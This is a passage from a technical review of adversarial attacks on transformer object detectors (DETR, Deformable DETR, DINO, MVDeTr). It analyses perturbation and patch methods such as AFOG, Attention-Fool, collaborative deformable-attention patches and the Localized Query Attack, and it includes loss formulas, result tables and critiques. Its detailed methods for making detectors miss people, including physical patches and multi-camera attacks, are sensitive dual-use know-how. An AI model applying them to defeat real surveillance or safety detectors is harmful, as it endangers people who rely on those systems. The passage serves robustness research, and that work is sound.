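The variants largely avoid this problem. AFOG-V gives every slot the same target wherever its box goes, and AFOG-F starts from boxes that already fit their targets. Yahn and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but attacking AlignDETR with the ordinary DINO loss would test this explanation. If its score then falls to about 5, the IoU-dependent loss was responsible for most of the difference.

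Whatever the cause, the general attack's objective works poorly on AlignDETR, which still scores 18.1 under it. Ten steps are enough to find far more damaging perturbations within the same budget. The general attack alone would have made AlignDETR look more than three times as robust as a DINO of the same size. A robustness test should therefore include several objectives and report the lowest score. The choice of objective also affects comparisons between attacks. Jayasundara and colleagues' attention attack beats the general AFOG on seven of eight detectors, but they do not compare it with AFOG-V.

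### What the weight map contributes

Yahn and colleagues ran the attack on each detector with and without the map. With the map, mAP after the attack was 15.1% lower on average. The largest reduction was 30.6%, on the DINO with InternImage.

These are percentages of a score that is already small. The full attack lowers InternImage's score from 56.9 to 7.3. Without the map, the score would be between 9.5 and 10.5, depending on which of the two scores the percentage refers to. Ordinary PGD on the class and box losses therefore removes about 47 points, and the map another two or three.

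The PGD attack of Nazeri and colleagues, which used only the labels, left DETR-R50 at 7.0 in its stronger setting, while AFOG left it at 4.1. If the map's gain on DETR-R50 is close to the average, AFOG without the map would leave the model at just under 5, so the map would explain less than half of the gap. The rest may come from the box loss or from differences in step size and budget. Yahn and colleagues never run AFOG without its box loss, so their results don't show how much attacking the boxes helps.

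### How visible the changes are

On DETR-R50, AFOG changes 97% of the pixels, so the weight map does not confine the perturbation to a few regions. The average change is 0.0173 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4.4/255. Uniform random noise with the same budget averages 4/255, and random noise lowered this detector's score by only about two points in Jayasundara and colleagues' test. The damage therefore comes from the pattern of the changes rather than their average size.

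Yahn and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but they report no test with human viewers. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small areas in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. Between AFOG's images and the originals, it is 0.87 for the two DETRs, about 0.83 to 0.87 for most other detectors and 0.81 for DETA. On the three convolutional detectors, AFOG's images are closer to the originals than TOG's by Euclidean distance but less similar by SSIM, which is 0.79 to 0.80 for AFOG and 0.86 to 0.88 for TOG.

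The attack is fast. Ten steps take 1.5 seconds per image for DETR-R50 on an A100 (a data-centre graphics processor), about 7 seconds for DINO with Swin-L, and 54 seconds for EVA.

### When the main object survives

When the general attack fails, the detector most often still finds the central subject of the photograph. In one example, the weight map concentrates on a distant person at the left edge, and the detector reports many false objects there but still finds the main subject. In another, the map misses a fire hydrant, which DETR still detects. The attack also leaves several correct detections in two of the five images shown for DINO with Swin-L.

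The weak gradient on confident detections may explain part of this. The detector is often most confident about a large object in the middle of the picture, so raising the ordinary class loss has little effect on that detection. If so, AFOG-V should succeed on many of the same images. Yahn and colleagues do not report that comparison, or how often the main object is still detected.

When the attack on DETR works, the attention map of the last encoder layer loses its shape. A point on an elephant at first attends mainly to the rest of the elephant, but by the eighth step it no longer does. When the attack fails, this attention pattern remains. Yahn and colleagues call the loss "catastrophic forgetting", a term that normally describes a network losing old skills as it trains on new data. Here, however, the parameters never change, and the clean photograph still produces the correct detections.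 The maps also don't establish that the broken attention causes the detection errors, since a perturbation that corrupts the backbone's features would disturb both the attention and the detections.

In the failures the paper lists for a picture of a couch, the ViTDet version keeps the right label but misplaces the box, while EVA keeps the box and changes the label to "bed". Either change can count as an error under COCO's scoring rules. For a robot that has to drive around the furniture, the wrong label would hardly matter, but the misplaced box could cause a collision.

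## A small image patch that draws the encoder's attention

AFOG disrupts DETR's attention only as a side effect of attacking its labels and boxes. An earlier attack, Attention-Fool, targets the attention directly. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) developed it for image-classification transformers and then adapted it to DETR. The attack places an adversarial patch near a corner of the image and makes the rest of the image draw its information from there.

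### One key for every query

In DETR's encoder, the score $q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d'}$ measures how well cell $i$'s query matches cell $j$'s key. This score determines how much of cell $j$'s value goes to cell $i$.

In the photograph of the dog and the bicycle, all 800 queries are compared with the same key for a given cell. If the queries point in similar directions, moving that key in their direction raises its score with all of them. Suppose a patch in the corner gives its cell such a key, and every query then gives that cell a weight of 0.99. Each cell on the dog now receives almost nothing from the rest of the dog and, like each cell on the bicycle, mostly receives the value of the patch's cell. The encoder adds this value to the vector each cell already has, so the dog's own features remain, but every cell now also carries the same vector from the patch.

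### Why ordinary gradient attacks miss this

PGD could in principle find this by itself, since its gradient passes through the attention weights, but the softmax makes that part of the gradient small. If a key has weight $a$, the derivative of $a$ with respect to the key's own score is $a(1-a)$. This is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.0099 at a weight of 0.99, about 25 times smaller.

The derivative is also small for a key with very little weight, and a patch in an empty corner usually starts with very little. The next table covers the case where the other 799 keys all have the same score.

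| Lead of the patch's key over the other scores | Weight | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| 6.68 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 11.28 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

When the patch's score is equal to the others, the gradient is so small that raising the score seems to have almost no effect, but raising it by 11 would give the patch nearly all the attention weight.

A change to the image can alter what a cell receives, $o_i$, in two ways:

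$$\Delta o_i \approx \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\Delta v_j \;+\; \sum_j \Delta\alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The left sum comes from changing the values under the old attention weights, and the right sum comes from changing the weights. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the median ratio of the attention part of the gradient to the value part is around 1 to 20 in most layers of the image classifiers ViT and DeiT and in the inner encoder layers of DETR. PGD therefore optimizes the patch mostly through its effect on the values, as if the attention weights were nearly constant. ViT models have larger ratios than DeiT models in their last layers and tend to be less robust to patches, which fits this explanation.

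### Three conditions that make the attack easier

Lovisotto and colleagues used random vectors in place of an image to test whether a patch can move a key far enough. Each coordinate of the vectors has mean $\mu$ and variance 1. They multiplied the vectors by $-w$ to get the queries and by $w$ to get the keys. The attacker may change one vector by up to $\epsilon$ in each coordinate, and succeeds if at least 95% of the queries give that vector's key a weight of 0.99 or more.

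Three conditions reduce the $\epsilon$ that the attacker needs: large projection weights $w$, a high dimension $d$, and inputs whose mean $\mu$ is far from zero. A short calculation shows why. When $\mu$ is positive, lowering every coordinate of the attacker's vector by $\epsilon$ raises its key's score with an average query by

$$w^2\,\mu\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{d}.$$

Each of DETR's attention heads has $d=32$ dimensions. With $w=1$ and $\mu=1$, a change of $\epsilon=2$ adds about 11.3 to the score, roughly the lead needed for a weight of 0.99 in the table above. If $w$ doubles, $\epsilon=0.5$ is enough. Random differences between the vectors raise these requirements somewhat. If $\mu=0$, the average gain is also zero, because the queries lie in all directions and any movement of the key brings it closer to some of them and further from others. With a large $\mu$, the queries form one cluster and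 the keys another on the opposite side, so a single movement can bring one key closer to every query.

Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. Their normalisation layers and bias terms usually shift the inputs to attention away from zero, and training enlarges the projection weights. Lovisotto and colleagues measured this enlargement by the largest singular value of $W_Q W_K^\top$, the product of the query and key projections. This value is the most that the product can magnify a vector, and it equals $w^2$ in the random-vector experiment. In DETR's encoder, it rises from about 1.3 before training to between 7.9 and 49.8 afterwards.

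### A loss on the scores

Attention-Fool avoids the softmax by attacking the scores that go into it. For one head in one layer, with $k_*$ as the key of the patch's cell, it raises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{q_j^\top k_*}{\sqrt{d'}} = \frac{\bar q^{\,\top} k_*}{\sqrt{d'}},$$

where $n$ is the number of cells and $\bar q$ is the average query. Raising this loss turns the key towards the average query or lengthens it in that direction. Every score has the same influence on the loss, $1/n$, whether its weight is 0.001 or 0.99. The attack also rescales the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1, so that it can compare heads. This step proved essential on the classifiers. Without it, the smallest ViT still classified half of the patched images correctly, and with it none.

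*Patch-Fool* (2022), an attack on image classifiers from the same time, raises the attention weights after the softmax. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two losses using the same optimiser and a patch covering 0.5% of the image. The Patch-Fool loss reduced the accuracy of ViT-B, a larger ViT, from 85.0% to 17.5%, while targeting the attention scores and labels together reduced it to 0.1%. Attacking the labels alone reduced it to 3.1%, so in this test the weights after the softmax were a worse target than the labels. Jayasundara and colleagues later targeted the scores before the softmax with their invisible perturbations.

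*Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that averaging over all queries works poorly because background and object features differ too much. One direction for the key may then suit the sky but not the dog, and the many background cells can outweigh the few that matter for detection.

### Why only the first layer

Attention-Fool attacks all layers at once on the classifiers, but on DETR it attacks only the head with the highest loss in the first encoder layer. Lovisotto and colleagues suspected that this layer is especially fragile because it receives large activations from the convolutional backbone. ViT, by contrast, normalises its vectors before each attention layer.

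Their own measurements don't show that the first layer is the obvious target. The ratios in this table come from 100 COCO images and the dilated DETR-R50.

| Encoder layer | Attention part of the gradient relative to the value part | Largest singular value after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.208 | 7.93 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 10.61 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 15.35 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 45.26 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 49.82 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 29.30 |

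Ordinary attacks neglect the attention weights less in the first layer than in any other, and the projections there magnify vectors least. Large activations could make up for the weaker projections, since a score also grows with the size of the vectors. The first layer also helps the attacker because most competing keys stay fixed. A patch can change only the keys of cells whose backbone features it reaches, whereas in later layers it can change all of them. Fixed competitors help because the loss raises one key's score regardless of the others, while the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

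Lovisotto and colleagues did not try the other layers on DETR. On the classifiers, no single layer was always best. Attacking only the first layer left ViT-B with 0.0% accuracy and DeiT-B with 36.3%, while attacking all layers together left them with 0.1% and 19.3%. The invisible perturbations of Jayasundara and colleagues do the most damage through DETR's last encoder layer, but they alter the whole image, so the best layer for a patch may be different.

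### The test on DETR

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked four pretrained versions of DETR on 100 COCO validation images, resized so that the shorter side was 800 pixels. They centred the patch 80 pixels from the top and left edges. In the plain models, a 64 by 64 pixel patch in that position covers one whole grid cell and parts of its eight neighbours. It takes up less than 0.64% of the image, and 0.5% of the photograph of the dog and the bicycle. The attack targets the key of the fully covered cell, one of at least 625 in the image, and optimises the patch for 1,000 PGD steps.

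The detection loss in this experiment is cross-entropy with DETR's no-object (background) class as the target. The goal, as in AFOG-V, is to hide every object. To avoid counting objects that the patch covers, the evaluation ignores any detected or true box with more than half its area under the patch. The table gives mAP for the 64-pixel patch.

| Model | Clean | Detection loss alone | Both losses | Attention loss alone |
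|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 |
| DETR-R50-DC5 | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 |
| DETR-R101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| DETR-R101-DC5 | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 |

On DETR-R101, the attention loss alone does as much damage as both losses together. The attention loss doesn't include labels, boxes or the no-object class, so the attack never specifies how detections should change. They fail because attention in the first encoder layer is misdirected. Lovisotto and colleagues interpret a score near 2 as meaning that the model misses the vast majority of objects. However, they don't report recall, and some of the drop in score could come from wrong labels or misplaced boxes.

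They also tested patches of 56 and 48 pixels. Adding the attention loss to the detection loss lowered mAP by a further 7 to 31 points in all twelve combinations of model and patch size. The attention loss alone lowered mAP more than the detection loss alone in nine of the twelve. Two of the three exceptions were on DETR-R50, where the difference was less than half a point. The third was on the dilated DETR-R50 with the smallest patch, where mAP was 32.60 with the attention loss and 27.69 with the detection loss. Even at 48 pixels, the two losses together reduced DETR-R101's mAP to 9.80, compared with 37.89 for the detection loss alone.

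### Tracing the damage to one cell

The patch disturbs several cells because the backbone's convolutions spread its influence to neighbouring ones. To test whether the targeted cell is responsible for the attack's effect, Lovisotto and colleagues replaced that cell's features just after the backbone with those from the clean image, and kept the patched image's features everywhere else.

Restoring this one cell largely recovered detection against the 64-pixel patches made with both losses. DETR-R101 rose from 2.07 to 48.85 and DETR-R50 from 21.03 to 51.85. The two dilated models scored 52.92 and 56.61, close to their clean results. Restoring the cell barely helped against patches made with the detection loss alone. All four models stayed between 17.51 and 38.96, so those patches must damage detection through other cells.

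After the backbone, information can pass between cells only through attention, since the other steps in an encoder layer process each cell separately. So if restoring one cell near the corner brings back a bicycle on the far side of the photograph, the damage must have reached the bicycle through attention. Some of it may have bypassed the other encoder cells, because the decoder's queries can attend to the patch's cell directly.

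The replacement does not show that the key alone causes the harm, because a cell's query, key and value all come from the same vector, and restoring that vector probably restores all three. The harm could come from what the other cells no longer receive, or from what the patch's value adds to them. The version of DETR that Carion and colleagues trained without encoder layers lost only 3.9 points, so detection can work fairly well without the encoder's exchange of information. That makes the added value a likely cause, though a network trained without an encoder has learned to compensate for its absence. Restoring only the key, and then only the value, would separate the two effects.

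### Remote patches without attention

A patch can make DETR miss objects far from it because any cell in the encoder's feature map can influence any other within a single layer. The formula for the attention weights doesn't reduce a key's influence with distance, though the positional encodings can have that effect.

A patch can also affect distant objects in a detector without global attention. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) built a patch that suppresses detections across the whole image in YOLOv3, a convolutional detector. They optimized the patch with PGD on the detector's ordinary loss, randomly varying its position, size, angle and brightness. A single patch works on many images. It lowered mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 55.4 to 13.8, and a printed copy also suppressed detections in a live webcam feed.

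Lee and Kolter's patch was much larger in proportion, covering 4% to 8% of the image, and had less influence on distant objects. When they placed it at the side of the scene, they had to enlarge it to hide objects further away, and even then some confident detections survived. This fits the idea that attention carries a patch's influence further than convolutions do. The two experiments are too different to prove it, because Lee and Kolter needed one patch that worked everywhere, while Attention-Fool could fit its patch to a known image and position. Lovisotto and colleagues do not report how DETR's losses vary with distance from the patch. Grouping missed objects by distance, with patches of equal size on both detectors, would test the idea directly.

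### The gap between backbones and other limits

Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that models with a ResNet-101 backbone are more vulnerable to Attention-Fool. The plain ResNet-101 model scores 2.07, against 21.03 for the plain ResNet-50 model, but the dilated models are much closer, at 4.19 and 7.34. With the 48-pixel patch, the dilated models score 17.05 and 18.94. The plain DETR-R50 is therefore the exception, and backbone depth alone does not explain its higher score. Yahn and colleagues also note that the attack gives inconsistent results with a ResNet-50.

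The cause is unknown, partly because the published results don't include how much weight the patch's key gained in each model. If few queries in DETR-R50 gave the key a high weight, the optimisation failed or the queries did not form a tight enough cluster. If most did and the model still detected the objects, the later layers must have corrected the damage.

The sample of 100 images is too small for differences of a few points to mean much, but large enough to trust a fall of 52 points. The images also seem easier than average, since the four models score 53 to 57 on them without a patch, compared with the 42.0 to 44.9 that Carion and colleagues report for the full validation set. This difference can distort comparisons between attacks in later papers. Jayasundara and colleagues list Attention-Fool's score on DETR as 21.0, beside scores for models that start at 42.1, so the patch appears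 to remove half of the score when it actually removed 60%. The 21.0 also comes from the version of DETR that resisted the attack best.

An attacker needs the model's parameters and access to its internal scores, and optimises the patch for one position in the image. Lovisotto and colleagues did not print the patch, move it after optimisation or try it on another detector. Nazeri and colleagues rightly cite the lack of transfer tests as a reason for caution. They also write that validation on variants of DETR is missing, but Lovisotto and colleagues tested the same four versions that Nazeri and colleagues attack.

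Attention-Fool also depends on dense attention. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (2025) explains that in deformable attention, the queries do not all share one set of keys.

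## Patches against deformable attention and the decoder

Deformable DETR computes each cell's sampling locations and attention weights from that cell's own vector, not from the content of the cells it samples. Lovisotto and colleagues captured DETR's attention by changing a single key, but in Deformable DETR, changing one cell doesn't make other cells sample it or give it more weight. To draw attention to one spot, an attacker has to change the vectors of the cells doing the sampling.

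Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, do this by attacking the sampling locations. They presented a revised version, *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, at the computer vision conference WACV in 2025. (Jayasundara and colleagues take another route on DINO and corrupt only the weights.)

### Moving the sampling points

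The attacker chooses a target location $T_k$ for each sampling point and adjusts the patch to lower the average squared distance between the points and their targets. For one head in one layer, with $n$ reading cells and $K$ points each, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert p_q + \Delta p_{qk} - T_k\big\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose a cell on the bicycle samples a point 720 pixels from the left and 490 from the top, and the target is at (100, 100), 732 pixels away. The gradient of the squared distance grows with the distance, so the loss pulls hardest on the points farthest from their target. The points can move this far because Zhu and colleagues put no limit on the size of the offsets.

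An attacker optimizing an ordinary detection loss would have trouble finding this attack. Deformable attention interpolates between the grid cells next to a sampling point, so the loss's gradient with respect to the point's location depends only on those cells. The gradient can show that moving the point a few pixels left would harm detection, but it contains no information about a patch on the other side of the image.

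The patch's influence must still reach the bicycle's cell to change its vector. The backbone's convolutions spread that influence mainly to cells near the patch. In the first encoder layer, other cells may sample these cells and pick up the change, which alters their sampling points in the next layer. The redirection can therefore spread across the image over the six layers.

Alam and colleagues add a loss that raises the scores that the softmax converts into attention weights. As printed, the loss raises the scores of all sampling points, and an equal increase in all of them cancels out in the softmax. This matters little if the first loss succeeds in moving all of a query's sampling points onto the target, because the query's weights add up to 1 and all of that weight then falls on the target.

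### Four versions of the attack

In the collaborative version, a source patch moves the sampling points to a target patch, whose pixels raise the detector's training loss. The attack optimises each patch for its own task. In the standalone version, a single patch draws the sampling points to itself and raises the loss.

The other two versions use no detection loss and need no labels. The inward attack pulls all the points to a target location with no special content, and the outward attack pushes them away from it. All four versions need white-box access.

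Alam and colleagues built the patches on 360 COCO images and tested them on 40. They resized the images to 768 by 768 pixels and varied the patch from 12 by 12 to 48 by 48 pixels, or 0.02% to 0.39% of the image. The collaborative attack split a similar area between its two patches. The two attacks that use the detection loss reduced AP to 0% even with small patches, while the inward and outward attacks needed larger ones.

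*Adversarial Attention Deficit* reports exact scores from a test of patch placement. The last row combines Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool, the two earlier attacks on dense attention. Clean AP is about 0.50.

| Attack | AP, patches spread evenly | AP, patches placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Inward | 0.055 | 0.221 |
| Outward | 0.032 | 0.127 |
| Standalone | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| Collaborative | 0.001 | 0.003 |
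| Dense-attention attack | 0.405 | 0.490 |

The outward attack does more damage than the inward one, even though it doesn't direct the points to any particular place. Moving the points away from the right locations seems to be enough to ruin detection, wherever they end up. The patch may also do some harm through the backbone, which this test doesn't measure separately.

The standalone and collaborative attacks both end so close to zero that the table can't show whether two patches are better than one. The table also lacks a patch optimised on the detection loss alone, like the one Lee and Kolter used to suppress YOLOv3 detections far from the patch, so it's unclear how much the sampling loss adds to the two strongest attacks. The inward and outward results do show that attacking the sampling points can work without any detection loss.

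Some evidence also suggests that the attack works through the intended mechanism. In one published sequence, AP falls from 47% after the first round of optimisation to 20% after 25 rounds and 0% after 50, while heat maps show more and more sampling points on the target. The example images usually have no boxes left, so the detector mostly fails by missing objects.

Models with more attention layers were harder to attack. Alam and colleagues attribute this to deeper models learning more intricate relationships. Their loss also covers every layer, so the same few pixels must move more sampling points in a deeper model.

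### The claim about whole-image noise

*Adversarial Attention Deficit* also reports that noise across the whole image does not harm Deformable DETR unless it is strong enough to obscure the picture. AP stays at 50.0% up to a budget of 32/255 and falls to 36.5% at 128/255.

These figures are not evidence that Deformable DETR resists bounded perturbations. AFOG reduced the same kind of model to 4.8 mAP with a budget of 8/255. A difference in units could explain part of the gap, because the study standardises its images. If its budget of 32/255 applies to the standardised values, that is about 7/255 in the original colours. Even that is close to AFOG's budget, so the noise must have been far from the most damaging available. The study doesn't explain how the noise was chosen, and random noise would give much the same result.

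### Seven cameras at once

Alam and colleagues also attacked MVDeTr, which locates pedestrians using several cameras. It projects the image features from every camera onto a shared map of the ground and combines them with deformable attention, so each cell of the map samples points in all the views. It outputs a map of where people are standing and uses no object queries. The attack was tested on Wildtrack, a dataset recorded by seven synchronised cameras around a courtyard.

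The score here is multi-object detection accuracy (MODA), which is 1 minus the ratio of errors (missed people plus false detections) to people present. A detector can score 0% and still find some of the people. For example, if 20 people are present and the detector finds 10 of them but also reports 10 who don't exist, its MODA is 0.

The same research group had already found that older patches fail on MVDeTr. In *Fool the Hydra*, Tarchoun, Alam and colleagues (2023) put patches designed for single-camera detectors on every person in all seven views, and MVDeTr's MODA stayed at 0.903. A patch built using MVDET, MVDeTr's convolutional predecessor, cut MVDET's MODA from 0.873 to 0.229, but MVDeTr's again stayed at 0.903.

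When Tarchoun and colleagues built a patch on MVDeTr and added a loss on the sampling points, MODA fell by 62.57% to about 0.34, and recall fell by 46.09% to about 50%. MODA equals recall minus the number of false detections per person, so the detector still found about half the people and reported roughly one false person for every six real ones. The results show that patches built on MVDET transfer badly to MVDeTr. They don't show that a successful attack has to target attention, because Tarchoun and colleagues did not build a patch on MVDeTr with the detection loss alone.

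The table shows how MODA changes as the later attacks of Alam and colleagues spread a constant number of altered pixels over more cameras. When all seven cameras are attacked, the standalone attack uses one patch of 46 by 46 pixels per camera, and the collaborative attack uses two patches of about 32 by 32 pixels per camera. Both attacks cover roughly 0.2% of the total view.

| Cameras with patches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
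|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 0.726 | 0.686 | 0.615 | 0.148 | 0.097 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| Collaborative | 0.637 | 0.515 | 0.241 | 0.087 | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.000 |

The two-patch design was more effective than a single patch in another test with patches in three cameras. A source patch 23 pixels wide and a target patch 32 pixels wide lowered MODA to 0.458, while a standalone patch 46 pixels wide, larger in area than the other two combined, lowered it only to 0.780. The attack on dense attention left MODA at about 0.88 at every patch size.

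The source and target patches don't need to be in the same view. MODA fell to 0.375 with source patches in three cameras and target patches in the other four, and to 0.250 with sources in four and targets in the other three. Sharing information between cameras helps MVDeTr when one view is blocked, but it also lets a patch in one view affect detection in the others. There is no result for target patches alone, so it isn't clear how much of the damage they would do without a source. With target patches in all seven cameras, increasing the number of source patches from one to four lowered MODA from 0.214 to zero.

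Alam and colleagues suggest clothing and static objects as possible carriers for patches, but they tested only digital images. They found that one generic patch, repeated at several positions, works about as well as separate patches fitted to each position.

### What a query carries through the decoder

The decoder is harder to influence by changing the image. In basic Deformable DETR, the object queries start out the same for every image and exchange information only with each other before they first sample the encoder's output. A patch therefore cannot move their first sampling points. From the second layer on, the queries contain information from the image, so an attacker can influence where they sample.

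Cross-attention also doesn't replace a query's hidden state. It adds to it. If $h_i$ is the state of query $i$ before cross-attention and $c_{ij}$ is what it receives from image cell $j$, the state afterwards is

$$h_i' = \mathrm{LN}\Big(h_i + \sum_j c_{ij}\Big).$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, so mainly its direction matters afterwards. The carried-over part $h_i$ is called the residual. Deformable cross-attention works the same way, as *RT-DETRv2 Explained in 8 Illustrations* (2025) shows for a real-time descendant of DETR.

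The residual connection limits how much one layer can change a query. If $h_i$ has length 10 and everything the query reads adds up to a vector of length 2, adding that vector to $h_i$ changes its direction by at most 11.5 degrees, even if all of the query's attention goes to a patch.

Research on language models shows that attention weights can be misleading on their own. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of a word's new vector comes from other words. The share was 84% to 97% for attention alone, but only about 16% to 19% with the residual connection and normalisation included. Those models process text with self-attention, so the percentages don't carry over to DETR's decoder.

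However, the residual can't protect a detection by itself. In the first decoder layer it contains no information about the image, and by the fifth it includes any information the query picked up from a patch in the first four layers.

The attention weights have a fixed component too. A key is the sum of a cell's content $c_k$ and its position $p_k$, and a query likewise combines a content part $c_q$ with a learned spatial part $p_q$. *Conditional DETR for Fast Training Convergence* (2021) expands the score, before scaling, as

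$$c_q^\top c_k + c_q^\top p_k + p_q^\top c_k + p_q^\top p_k .$$

The last term does not depend on any pixel, so a query that specialises in the right side of the image may stay biased toward that side whatever a patch on the left contains.

### The Localized Query Attack

Wang and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing published the Localized Query Attack (LQA) in *Sensors* in March 2026. It targets both the encoder and the decoder with a patch on the object itself. The patch is meant to work on many images of people and on detectors other than the DETR model they built it on.

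The encoder loss raises the attention scores between the patch's cells and the other cells inside the same detection box. Cells on one person have similar features, so a single patch should match many of them. During optimisation, the patch moves to random positions in the box. The patch's attention gain on object cells is 4.8 times its gain on background cells, compared with 1.3 times for Patch-Fool, which targets the whole image.

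The published formula seems to reverse the roles of the patch and the object. In the paper's notation, it increases the patch's attention to the object, but the stated aim is to make the object attend to the patch.

An encoder loss of this kind may also help a patch affect the decoder. Carion and colleagues found that DETR's decoder attends mostly to the extremities of objects, such as heads and legs. A patch in the middle of a person could miss those areas unless the encoder has already spread the patch's influence to them.

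### A loss on the residual's share

For the decoder, Wang and colleagues adapt a method for interpreting translation models from *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022). The method splits the output of cross-attention into a contribution from each source word and one from the residual. Ferrando and colleagues found that translation models sometimes attend to uninformative symbols, such as the final full stop, when the next word depends mostly on the decoder's earlier output.

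Wang and colleagues' version, the joint attention matrix, has a row for each object query, a column for each image cell and a final column for the residual. They scale the entries so that the magnitudes in each row add up to 1. The decoder loss then reduces the residual's share.

The loss makes a query depend more on the image without specifying which part. Suppose a query's output is 70% residual, 10% patch and 20% other image cells. If the attack lowers the residual's share to 40% and the other shares grow in proportion, the patch rises to 20% and the other cells to 40%. The patch's share doubles, but so does the share of the cells that show the real person. Wang and colleagues would have preferred to raise the patch's share directly, but they had no reliable way to determine which patch cell belongs to which query.

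They support the approach with a measurement on DETR, where the similarity between the residual and the cross-attention output rises from layer to layer. They interpret this as the patch's influence shrinking. The rise shows that later layers change the queries less, but the patch may still have influence, because the residual may already contain what the patch contributed earlier.

The full attack has two more terms. One pushes detections towards the background class, and the other keeps the patch smooth.

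### Transfer to five detectors

Wang and colleagues optimised the patch on DETR with the training images of INRIA Person, a pedestrian dataset, and tested it on five other detection transformers, using INRIA's 288 test images and 1,695 COCO images that contain people. The patch's size was 0.13 times the height of each person's box, so it covered about 4% of the box's area if the box was two and a half times as tall as it was wide.

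The table shows the remaining mAP for the person class at an IoU threshold of 0.5, calculated from the reported drops. GNS, which rescales gradients to improve transfer between transformers, was the second-best method on average.

| Detector | INRIA, clean | GNS | LQA | COCO, clean | GNS | LQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor DETR | 80.9 | 46.5 | 16.5 | 63.6 | 32.0 | 15.7 |
| DAB-DETR | 79.8 | 42.3 | 19.4 | 64.8 | 34.1 | 21.5 |
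| Conditional DETR | 75.0 | 17.8 | 6.5 | 51.1 | 20.1 | 15.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 81.2 | 36.0 | 24.6 | 65.6 | 37.5 | 27.7 |
| DINO, Swin | 85.0 | 62.9 | 46.5 | 64.9 | 42.3 | 34.1 |

LQA does the most damage to every detector on both datasets. The lead of "up to 18.38%" over the second-best method in the paper's introduction is the difference in mAP points between the average falls on INRIA, 57.67 for LQA and 39.29 for GNS. The abstract has an improvement of about 20% with no dataset specified, which is most likely the same 18.38 rounded up. In relative terms, LQA's average fall on INRIA is 47% larger than that of GNS.

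On COCO, the lead is 10.37 points. The paper reports only 4.97 because it gives LQA's average as 33.82, when LQA's five results average 39.22.

The results on Deformable DETR seem to conflict with Alam and colleagues' finding that attacks designed for dense attention barely work on it. In Wang and colleagues' test, Patch-Fool lowered the model's mAP on INRIA by 42.5 points, but AdvPatch, a simpler method that raises background scores and doesn't target attention, lowered it by 36.5. A patch on a person can corrupt that person's features in the backbone even if no distant cell attends to the patch. The two studies also differ in patch size, classes and IoU threshold.

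Four of the five detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone. The fifth, DINO with a Swin backbone, had the smallest performance drop under all six attack methods on INRIA, which fits the earlier evidence that attacks transfer best between similar backbones.

Wang and colleagues did not test a plain grey patch of the same size, which would show how much mAP falls simply because something covers the person. They also did not compare their attack with Attention-Fool, and they adapted the rival methods to DETR themselves.

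### Which loss does the work

Wang and colleagues added the two attention losses to AdvPatch one at a time. The table gives the fall in mAP on INRIA, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Losses | Anchor | DAB | Conditional | Deformable | DINO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 32.7 | 26.4 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 16.7 | 30.1 |
| With decoder loss | 35.3 | 30.2 | 44.7 | 40.5 | 21.5 | 34.4 |
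| With encoder loss | 56.4 | 61.2 | 55.5 | 49.3 | 33.6 | 51.2 |
| With both | 64.4 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 56.6 | 38.5 | 57.7 |

The encoder loss adds 21 points on average. The decoder loss adds 4 points without the encoder loss and 6 or 7 with it, though on DAB-DETR, adding it to the encoder loss makes the attack slightly weaker. The decoder loss therefore strengthens the attack modestly on most of these detectors, as one would expect from a loss that can't favour the patch over the rest of the image.

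How the attack weights its losses matters almost as much as the encoder loss. LQA adjusts the weights at every step according to how fast each loss is changing. Equal weights reduce the average fall from 57.7 to 38.4, slightly less than GNS achieves. However, the adaptive weights add up to 10 and the equal weights add up to 3, while the smoothness term has the same weight in both cases. Some of the 19-point difference could therefore come from the adaptive weights putting less relative emphasis on smoothness. A run with equal weights that add up to 10 would settle this.

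### The physical tests

Wang and colleagues filmed scenes with the patch displayed on a screen, and ran Anchor DETR and Deformable DETR on the video. They counted detections with a confidence above 0.7. Their evidence is a video and four still frames per detector, taken between 1 and 12 seconds into the recording. They conclude that the attack is practical, but give no success rate and report no control with something harmless on the screen.

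The threshold also makes it easier for a patch to succeed than in the digital tests, where mAP is calculated without such a cut-off. Wang and colleagues report that lighting, viewing angle and the medium displaying the patch strongly affect the result.

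## Corrupting the encoder's attention without a detection loss

The attacks in the last two sections use visible patches, and most also use a detection loss. In August 2026, Jayasundara and colleagues showed that an attack can work without either one. Their attack changes the whole image slightly, as AFOG does, but its only objective is to corrupt the attention scores inside the encoder. They describe it as the first attack on object detectors to do this with a bounded perturbation.

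### From detected boxes to attention scores

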